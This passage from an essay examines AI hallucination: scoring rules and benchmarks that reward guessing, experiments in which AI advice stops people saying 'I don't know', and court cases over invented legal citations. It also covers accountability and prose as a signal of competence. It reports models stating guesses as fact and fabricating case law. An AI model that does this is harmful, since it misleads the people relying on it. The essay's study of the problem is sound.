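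Cautious phrases are part of how professionals write, so a fluent writer can produce them as easily as confident ones. Readers can't learn where the writer is unsure from a hedge that could appear in every report, like the accountant's line about the principal customer.

### When an answer is worth giving

How sure someone needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and silence earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

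p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

Answering beats silence only if this is more than zero, which means

p > c/(1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good (c = 1), one should answer only when more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% when the harm is three times the good (c = 3) and to 90% when it is nine times the good (c = 9). An accountant who is 80% sure should therefore answer a colleague's question when c = 3 but, with the same knowledge, should not sign a note for a bank when c = 9.

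The rule works only for people who are reasonably well calibrated. Someone who feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time will answer when c = 3 and lose 0.6 points per answer on average.

Silence can also do harm. A physician who suspects a stroke can't wait until she is certain. If declining to answer loses d points, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 9 and d = 4, for example, she should act once she is more than 50% sure. Professionals also have options between answering and silence, such as asking another question, ordering a test or sending the case to a specialist. And the rule applies only when there is a right answer, so it doesn't help with what Delacroix and colleagues call hermeneutic uncertainty.

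### Tests that reward guessing

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold for answering is zero, and any guess that might be right is better than silence. Students know this, so they guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods, partly for the same reason. Of the ten popular tests of AI systems they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use scores on such tests to choose between versions of a model, so they may favour the version that guesses.

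OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives two models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row is calculated from the others, with one point off for each wrong answer.

| Result per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score if c = 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Score if c = 1 | −51 | −4 |

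The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of a full point, even the more careful model would have scored higher by declining every question.

The tests help explain why guessing persists, but Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, but a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text only once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to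 answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A model could be calibrated in one sense and still state a guess as fact. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may correctly give every date a probability of about 1 in 365. But to write a sentence giving the birthday, it has to pick one date, and the reader sees that date stated as fact, without the probability.

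In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They tested this on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but they were still much too confident. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

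Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers conflict. With no scoring rule stated, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but with one point deducted for each error, it raised the average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28. A company that advertised only accuracy would therefore have a reason not to use the remedy.

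This is good evidence that the usual tests favour guessing. It is weaker evidence that changing the tests would change the models, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models under the scoring they recommend.

### Models that hold back

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that penalises wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October and November 2026, leading models' rates differed widely.

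| Model | Setting | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% |

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc claimed that models must always produce an answer and so can't suspend judgement. A language model does always produce text, but the text can be "I don't know". Gemini 4 Argon declined to answer almost all the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, so the claim is false as a description of what models do. Defenders could say that writing "I don't know" is not the same as suspending judgement, but the difference matters little to a hospital that wants to avoid invented answers.

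A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The most accurate model on that leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 43. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24% wrongly and declined only about 9%, which means it guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it missed. A buyer therefore needs to know both a model's accuracy and its guessing rate, and has to decide how much harm a wrong answer would do.

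Newer versions aren't always more restrained. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates also differ between companies, although they all publish results on much the same tests, which suggests that the way popular tests are scored only partly explains why models guess.

AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall of facts, many of which an agent with web search could look up. In a professional document such as a consultant's memo, the writer may be unsure about three of the 40 claims. Declining to write the memo would be useless. The writer needs to mark those three claims and leave the other 37 unmarked, which a test of single questions doesn't measure.

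### Adjusting to new information

Handling uncertainty also means changing one's mind by the right amount. Medical schools test this with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis and then adds a new finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced clinicians takes the test first, and each answer earns credit in proportion to how many of them chose it. If six panel members choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, a candidate gets a full mark for +1, half a mark for 0 and a sixth of a mark for +2.

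*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 750 questions of this kind. The best models matched or outperformed medical students on several of the exams, but did worse than senior trainees and fully qualified physicians. The models also chose the ends of the scale too often, treating each new finding as nearly decisive.

The models in that comparison are more than a year old, so the ranking may no longer hold. The scoring would also be a problem for newer models, because it measures agreement with experienced clinicians, and Meehl's comparisons showed that they can be wrong together. A model that judged a finding better than the panel did would lose marks. Patients' eventual diagnoses would be a fairer standard, but each question would require many patients to establish how much a finding should have counted.

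### Six questions about films

A professional who consults a model that guesses can still decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether people do so, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and was free to decline. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, and a modest model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. They counted blank answers, "I don't know" and random typing as declining, but a hesitant "green?" as an answer.

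In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people, using recorded advice. In the second experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without the advice and 3% with it.

The third experiment, called Study 2, added payments for some of its 812 participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. This is the rule with c = 1, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. After each question, all participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

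| Group in Study 2 | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 55% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money | 1% | 10% | 89% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 46% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 81% | 73.5 |

The share of right answers appears to be a share of all six questions, including any that a participant declined. The analysis includes all 812 people, and anyone who declined every question would have had no score if the share covered only the answers given. The wrong answers are then whatever remains, and the expected payoffs per question, using the unrounded shares, are:

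- Without AI: 10 × (0.334 − 0.455) = −1.2 cents
- With AI: 10 × (0.173 − 0.809) = −6.4 cents

Over six questions, the average participant would lose about 7 cents without AI and 38 cents with it. If the share covered only the answers given, the losses would be 2.6 and 6.4 cents per question, so the group with AI would still do much worse.

Both groups would have done better to decline every question. Even without AI, people were right on only about 42% of the questions they chose to answer, below the 50% they needed, and AI advice made them do much worse.

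AI had a larger effect on calibration. Without AI, average confidence was close to the percentage of right answers, at 29.6 against 28% when no money was at stake and 37.7 against 33% when it was. With AI and no money at stake, confidence was 75.9 but only 10% of answers were right. Comparing averages is the weakest test of calibration, and some people may not treat a confidence scale as a probability, but neither point could plausibly explain a 66-point gap.

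### A failed prediction about money

Before Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that money would make people decline to answer more often, but that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. Money made no significant difference to how often people declined in either group. The researchers thought that people might have forgotten the payment rule, or that asking about confidence had encouraged guessing. In Study 3, with 843 people, they showed the rule with every question and dropped the confidence ratings. Study 4, with 853 people, displayed the AI advice automatically, as search engines and office software increasingly do.

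| Share of questions declined | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3 (advice on request) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 (advice always shown) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Money now made people with AI decline to answer more often, but its effect was no weaker for them than for people without AI. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In Study 3, money also reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and increased the share they got right from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people with AI can still use their own judgement but are less willing to. That seems reasonable, though most of AI's effect on declining remained.

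### Was it foolish to trust the advice?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. But whether it makes sense to follow an adviser depends on what you can know beforehand, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions and the model to produce wrong answers. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on one question but were frequently right on the other five. Someone used to models like these could reasonably think the advice more than 50% likely to be right, and under the rule they should then answer.

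The experiments therefore show that people failed to notice bad advice, but not that they were irrational to stop saying "I don't know". People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, which is better evidence of a mistake, because some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out.

Many participants probably just copied the AI's suggestions. In the groups with AI and no money at stake, 7% to 11% of answers were right, and someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 6% to 11% of the questions. One of the three recorded answers about a cartoon turtle said it was green, which the researchers' marking key accepts. One of the answers about the football team described white shirts with blue trim. The key accepts "white", so the exact score from copying depends on how the markers treated the blue trim.

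It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI. The experiments compared AI advice with no advice, so the same wrong answers from a stranger or an old film guide might have had a similar effect. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. But that finding comes from studies in which people average their own estimate with an adviser's, and most participants here probably had no estimate of the turtle's colour. The experiments also cannot show that fluent wording made the difference, because all the advice was fluent.

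Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who delegate to a model may inherit its failure to suspend judgement. If so, people who consult a model that often answers "I don't know" might decline to answer more often themselves. Nobody in these experiments saw such a model, but it would be easy to repeat them with Gemini 4 Argon's answers.

The participants were members of the public, recruited online for a basic payment of 30 pence, and the subject was film trivia. A radiologist or an accountant knows more about their subject and so may be better able to spot a bad suggestion, but may also have stopped checking after months of good ones. The penalty was only 10 cents, and the participants had no professional reputation at risk. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether larger stakes or a threat to reputation would restore more of the willingness to decline to answer.

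## Answering for the work

In the film experiments, a wrong answer cost people 10 cents at most, and nobody asked them to defend it. Professionals are usually more accountable for their work. Accountability means being identifiable as responsible for a piece of work, and having to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) also includes in its definition whom people answer to, what they answer for, and under which rules.

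In the warehouse case, each part could make the memo more reliable. If the consultant's name is on it, the furniture company can look into her earlier work and knows whom to ring when returns increase. If she expects to have to explain the sentence about the southern site, she has a reason to check it before writing it. If she has to correct it, she gets the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein think good judgement depends on. The risk of losing her fee gives her a reason to do dull checks that no client would notice.

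The company cannot tell from the text of the two identical memos who will do any of this, but it can tell from a signature. A signature does not show that the signer visited the warehouse, because the man who typed four lines into a chatbot could also sign. It is evidence of checking only if people who haven't checked are reluctant to sign, which depends on what happens to those who get caught.

### Whose claim is it?

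The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes assertion as taking on a commitment. A consultant who asserts that the southern site can absorb all current functions must justify the claim if challenged, or withdraw it. She also allows others to repeat it and refer any challenge to her. The company's director can therefore pass the claim on to the board and send a doubtful member to the consultant.

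Brandom distinguishes being committed to a claim from being entitled to it. The consultant is both, because she checked. The man with the chatbot commits himself to the same claim by sending the memo, but he isn't entitled to it. A signature shows that someone is committed to a claim, but the reader has to find out some other way whether that person is entitled to it.

It is less clear whether a model can be committed to anything. Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to make the same sounds, which has no idea what follows from the claim or what would count against it. Unlike the parrot, today's models can give reasons, answer objections and withdraw a claim. But a chatbot asked the same question in a new conversation may give a different answer and have no record of the first. A firm could fix this by giving an agent a memory and a log of its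 sources. The agent could then explain and correct its work, but it would still have no licence to lose and no money to compensate a client.

In practice, whoever puts the text forward answers for it. A lawyer who files a paragraph written by a model is asserting it to the court. If a company lets a chatbot talk to customers directly, nobody signs the text, so the company has to answer for it. Air Canada disputed this in 2024, arguing before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Developers usually warn users that a model can make mistakes, but the warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones.

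### When having to answer improves judgement

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological research on what people do when they expect to have to justify themselves. Accountability could reduce a bias, make it worse or have no effect. People were most likely to think self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, cared about how people reached their judgements and had a legitimate reason to ask. Accountability mainly corrected errors caused by too little attention, and it could not make up for a lack of training.

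Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four disputed issues, including capital punishment. Some were promised anonymity, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Those who knew the other person's politics shifted their opinions in that direction. Those who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, considered more sides of the issue. Those who had already committed themselves put most of their effort into defending what they had said.

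An analyst who knows that the partner wants the warehouse closed is therefore likely to find reasons for closing it. Asking the analyst to explain the memo after it has gone out may produce only a better defence of it, and if the explanation is in writing, AI can write that too.

Institutions also have to choose between judging people by their results and judging them by how they reached a decision. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that, in experiments, people who had to explain their process were better calibrated and less inclined to keep investing in failing projects. Judging the process suits work like the warehouse consultant's, where nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. But Patil and colleagues think the experiments may overstate its benefits. Participants usually weren't told what their evaluators considered a good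 process, so they had to think broadly. Employees generally do know, and they can protect themselves by following the approved procedure even when it is a bad one.

### Invented cases in the High Court

Fabricated legal citations are a good test of accountability. A lawyer must sign a filing, explain it and correct it, and can be punished for it, while anyone can check whether a cited case exists. The main English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together.

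In one case, a man sought temporary housing from a London council. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. The reference number for one belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" a council to provide housing while it reviews a decision, but the Act says "may". When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, she drafted a reply calling the errors "cosmetic", and the law centre that had instructed her sent it almost unchanged. A judge ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

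She denied using AI, and nobody established where the citations came from. The High Court thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and falsely denied it.

The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and another company. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real cases did not support the argument. The client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had not checked it. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application, which the High Court took as a sign that the solicitor had not meant to deceive anyone, since such an attempt was bound to fail.

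The court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's research, just as they answer for a trainee's work. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, because published guidance had not been enough, and warned that it would ask about those measures in future cases.

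Possible sanctions range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The court referred the barrister and both solicitors to their regulators. It found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because she was so junior. It also wanted the regulator to look into the people who had trained and supervised her, whose conduct proceedings against her alone could not address.

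She argued that other authorities supported the same legal principles, so her citations were like wrong labels on tins that held the right product. The court replied that this missed the point. Brandom's account helps to explain why. A citation should show the judge where to find the justification for a claim, and hers did not. She had also misstated the Act, so the law she presented was itself partly wrong.

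The High Court also doubted that asking an AI tool not to answer when unsure would reduce the risk much. That doubt now looks too pessimistic, given how rarely Gemini 4 Argon guesses. But a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, and this check works whichever model they used.

### Who was taken in by the prose?

Most of the errors in cases like these were failures to verify, though the cases seem to be just what Capraro fears. A reader is taken in by prose if its quality persuades them that it is right. The law centre trusted specialist barristers and did not normally check their citations, so it would probably have missed clumsily written fakes too. The solicitor in the bank case trusted his client. The client is more likely to have been taken in, because he had complete confidence in what he found, though that confidence could have come from the tools' reputation as much as from their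 prose.

The recipients were not fooled. The council's solicitor searched for the cases, and a judicial assistant checked all 45 citations in the bank case. In *Mata v Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the court ordered a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited. He got ChatGPT to supply extracts, and the judge called the legal analysis in them "gibberish".

The known cases cannot show how often courts accept invented authorities, because if a judge accepted one and the other side never looked it up, there would be nothing to report.

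Lawyers have opponents who benefit from finding their mistakes, but scientists often don't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of these. Scientists put their names on papers just as lawyers put theirs on filings, and a reference is about as easy to look up as a case, but a name does little to make work reliable if nobody checks it.

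Looking up a citation won't reveal that a real case has been misdescribed, so somebody has to read the decision. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* discusses a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

### Penalties and the number of cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He does not think that is many, all things considered. Charlotin notes on the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that it does not cover the wider set of fake citations.

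Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. In a separate field, 158 of the lawyers' entries listed a sum of money. The median was $3,000 and the maximum about $110,000, though these sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

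Courts also punish lawyers for how they respond when someone finds the error. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A court in Oregon called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. Masnick reports on a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

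The number of cases did not fall immediately after *Ayinde*. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The number declined in 2026, when Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that rate, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

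The latest figures will probably rise, because some cases take months to reach the database. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. But the database had only 690 cases by mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have found most of the other 254 later.

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives some reason to doubt this, because rates of legal hallucination have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. Penalties were also rising at the time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* contrasts earlier penalties of $1,500 to $5,000 with a $15,500 fine in Oregon. The timing of the decline therefore can't show whether lawyers were deterred or just had better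 software.

Deterrence has clearly been incomplete. Vaquill counted 207 American cases involving lawyers in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October, although more lawyers may have been using AI by then. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post from November, quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI response. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

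A typical fine gives a lawyer little reason to check citations. Suppose checking 20 citations takes two hours and costs $600. If the only risk is a $3,000 fine, checking saves money only when the chance of being fined without checking is above 20%. Most lawyers care more about suspension and disgrace, but the same reasoning applies. As models improve, errors become rarer and the lawyer who signs has less reason to look for them, although each remaining error can do as much harm as before.

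### Signing more than one can check

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame for something they had little power to control, which protects the system and the people behind it. In one of her examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators got much of the blame, but a light on their control panel had misled them because it showed only that a valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

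Professionals who sign AI drafts could end up in this position. Suppose a solicitor's firm expects her to sign 60 AI-drafted letters a day. A proper check takes 20 minutes, so she can check only 24 in an eight-hour day. If 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, and she catches every error in the letters she checks, the other 36 will still include an average of 0.72 letters a day with serious errors, or between three and four in a five-day week. She signs every letter, so recipients can't tell which ones she checked. When one goes wrong, it will be obvious that she signed it without checking, but less obvious that somebody else set the number she had to sign.

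The trainee barrister in *Ayinde*, by contrast, had five cases to look up and could have done so for free. Even so, the court asked who had given her work beyond her competence. It also cleared the law centre's paralegal of all fault, because she had passed every query to the barrister or her supervisor and followed instructions. An American judge made a similar distinction in a case Law360 described in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. All three lawyers had broken professional rules, but the judge did not fine the one who had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it.

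### Making firms or developers pay

The solicitor with 60 letters can't hire a colleague or choose a better model, but her firm can, and it has a reason to if it must pay for the errors. It also sees enough letters to measure how often they are wrong. Employers are already generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. A firm's reputation can also suffer even when no individual is blamed, as with the KPMG report on AI that contained AI hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*).

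A firm may still avoid a penalty if it has the right documents. The firm in Brinsa's example could point to an AI policy and training for over 200 staff, and the court penalised only the lawyer, who had to pay $2,500 himself. He had some power within the firm, as chair of its AI subcommittee. But if a written policy were enough to protect a firm, the firm would have little reason to ask whether its staff had time to follow the policy.

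Developers can fix a fault for every user at once, and they often know more than a customer about how a model fails. But they don't know which case a lawyer is arguing, and the lawyer can check the citations. American courts have held lawyers responsible even when the tool was made for legal research. A study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that such tools invented material at rates of 17% to 33%. Developer liability seems fairest where the seller promised reliability or the user had no practical way to check. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate a client who lost a case over a fake citation.

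Responsibility can be shared, and the parts of accountability don't all have to fall on the same person or organisation.

| Who answers | Can they explain a claim? | Can they correct the document? | What can they lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional who signs | Yes, if they did or checked the work | Yes | Licence, reputation, some money |
| Firm | Only if someone there knows the case | Yes | Money and clients |
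| Developer | How the model works, but rarely why it made this claim | No, but they can improve the model | Money and customers |
| AI agent | Often, if it kept records | Yes, if it has access | No licence or money |

Compensation is the easiest part of responsibility for the work to transfer to someone else. If the furniture company closes the northern warehouse because of a bad memo, a consultancy, an insurer or an AI developer can compensate it. But before it closes the site, it needs someone who can explain how the southern warehouse will handle the returns.

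## Polished text as evidence of competence

A company can't watch a consultant work before hiring her, and often it has little to go on except reports she has already written. These show it only whether she writes well, so it has to infer from her prose whether she is competent. That inference was reasonable as long as incompetent people found it hard to produce a polished report.

### What makes a signal informative

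The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can't see how productive an applicant is, but can see how much education the applicant has. Spence assumed for the sake of argument that education teaches nothing useful. Employers can still learn something about an applicant's productivity from it, provided that less productive people need more money, time or effort to get it.

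His example has two groups of workers, who produce 1 and 2 units of value. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers do better without education if

1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1

and the more productive workers do better with it if

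2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* < 2

Suppose employers set the required level of education at 1.5. To gain 1, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 and a more productive worker only 0.75, so only the more productive worker gets the education. Employers then find that educated workers are more productive, and nobody has a reason to behave differently.

The same reasoning applies if y is how polished a report is. A consultant who understands the case already knows what to put first and what to leave out, while one who doesn't has to imitate the structure and vocabulary of people who do, and avoid the parts they don't understand.

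Now suppose AI makes polish ten times cheaper for everyone, so that it costs the incompetent y/10 and the competent y/20. The signal still works if clients raise the required level to somewhere between 10 and 20. In practice, prose can't become ten times more polished, though reports can certainly become longer. The signal fails completely if AI also makes the cost the same for both groups, say y/10, because any level high enough to put off the incompetent then puts off the competent as well. A cheap signal can still work if other people can't produce it, as with a password that its owner types without effort.

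People who had thought a problem through may also have written clearly without trying to impress anyone. AI weakens this link too, because people can now produce clear text without having thought the problem through.

There is some evidence that AI can now write personal statements for medical training applications as persuasively as applicants do. A small pilot study, *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, detected no significant difference in persuasiveness between the two, although a study this small could easily have missed one.

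### How far polish should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the mistake that an institution makes if it goes on trusting polish as before. Suppose that 30% of the authors who send it reports are competent. Of these, 90% write polished reports, and so do 20% of the others. The chance that the author of a polished report is competent is then

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

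If AI raises the share of incompetent authors with polished reports from 20% to 85%, the chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 0.27 / 0.865 ≈ 31%

The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 authors.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competent authors with polished reports | 270 | 270 |
| Competent authors with unpolished reports | 30 | 30 |
| Other authors with polished reports | 140 | 595 |
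| Other authors with unpolished reports | 560 | 105 |
| Chance that the author of a polished report is competent | 66% | 31% |
| Chance that the author of an unpolished report is competent | 5% | 22% |

An institution that knew only that 30% of authors are competent would now learn almost nothing from a polished report. If it kept using the old figure, it would overestimate the author's chance of being competent by 35 percentage points, expecting about 570 of the 865 authors with polished reports to be competent when only 270 would be. Bad prose is also weaker evidence of incompetence than before, since 22% of the people who write badly are now competent, up from 5%.

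A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the share of competent authors who show the signal divided by the share of other authors who show it. Seeing the signal multiplies the odds that an author is competent by this ratio. In this example the ratio for polish falls from 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to 0.9/0.85 = 1.06, which is close to 1, the value at which polish would be worthless as evidence.

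The figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that competent authors gain nothing from AI, since raising their share from 90% to 98% would bring the final estimate only to 33%. It does depend on the institution using the reports to judge their authors' competence. An institution that only wanted the reports would lose much less if AI made most of the 455 additional polished ones correct.

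The institution could discover its mistake without testing anyone. Before AI, it received 410 polished reports from every 1,000 authors, and now it receives 865. If only 300 of those authors are competent, at most 35% of the polished reports can come from competent authors, so the old estimate of 66% must now be too high. A personnel department that handles thousands of applications could do this calculation, but a manager who commissions two reports a year would not have the necessary counts.

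### Why text that is easy to read persuades

Good prose may sway readers even when they know it is weak evidence of competence. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy something feels to take in. This is the reader's experience, whereas fluency in the ordinary sense is a quality of the text. People often treat this feeling as information about something else, such as whether a statement is true.

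In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000), Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that people thought rhyming sayings such as "woes unite foes" described human behaviour more accurately than non-rhyming versions such as "woes unite enemies". The difference largely disappeared when the researchers told people to separate what a saying claimed from how it was worded.

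In a 2006 paper, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer studied how readers judge authors. He took personal statements by applicants for graduate study in English literature and replaced ordinary words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The more words he replaced, the less willing readers were to admit the applicant. Readers may have been objecting to clumsy writing, since a thesaurus often supplies the wrong word. But Oppenheimer also compared two existing translations of a passage by Descartes, and readers of the simpler one thought the author more intelligent. Readers also thought an author less intelligent when the same words were printed in a font that was hard to read.

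These results complicate the idea that professional-sounding text impresses institutions. A report full of long words may sound professional but be tiring to read, which would count against its author. Before AI, many professionals had trouble writing text that was both technically correct and easy to follow. A language model can produce such text on request, so its users can benefit from both qualities.

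In Oppenheimer's last experiment, some readers were given a faint copy of a text, apparently printed with low toner. They rated the author as more intelligent than readers of a clear copy did. They could see why the text was hard to read and had apparently overcorrected for it. Readers who knew that AI had made a text easy to read might likewise stop crediting the author for its fluency.

Institutions that want to treat AI-written prose differently would first have to identify it. Northwestern University's *When ChatGPT writes scientific abstracts, can it fool study reviewers?* (2023) reports that reviewers spotted 68% of ChatGPT's abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. They were therefore 4.9 times as likely to flag an AI-written abstract as a real one. At those rates, if half of a pile of abstracts were AI-written, a flagged abstract would have an 83% chance of being AI-written.

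*Confidence without consensus?* repeated the exercise with newer models. Eight urologists each read 60 abstracts, made up of the originals from 15 published studies and versions of each by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They recognised 49.3% of the AI versions and 62.4% of the human abstracts, and wrongly attributed the other 37.6% of the human abstracts to AI. AI versions were therefore only 1.3 times as likely as human abstracts to be labelled AI. By the same calculation as before, 57% of the abstracts labelled AI would be AI-written if both kinds were equally common. Besides using newer models, the urology study had AI versions that described real research, whereas the earlier reviewers read made-up abstracts and may have noticed something odd in the content.

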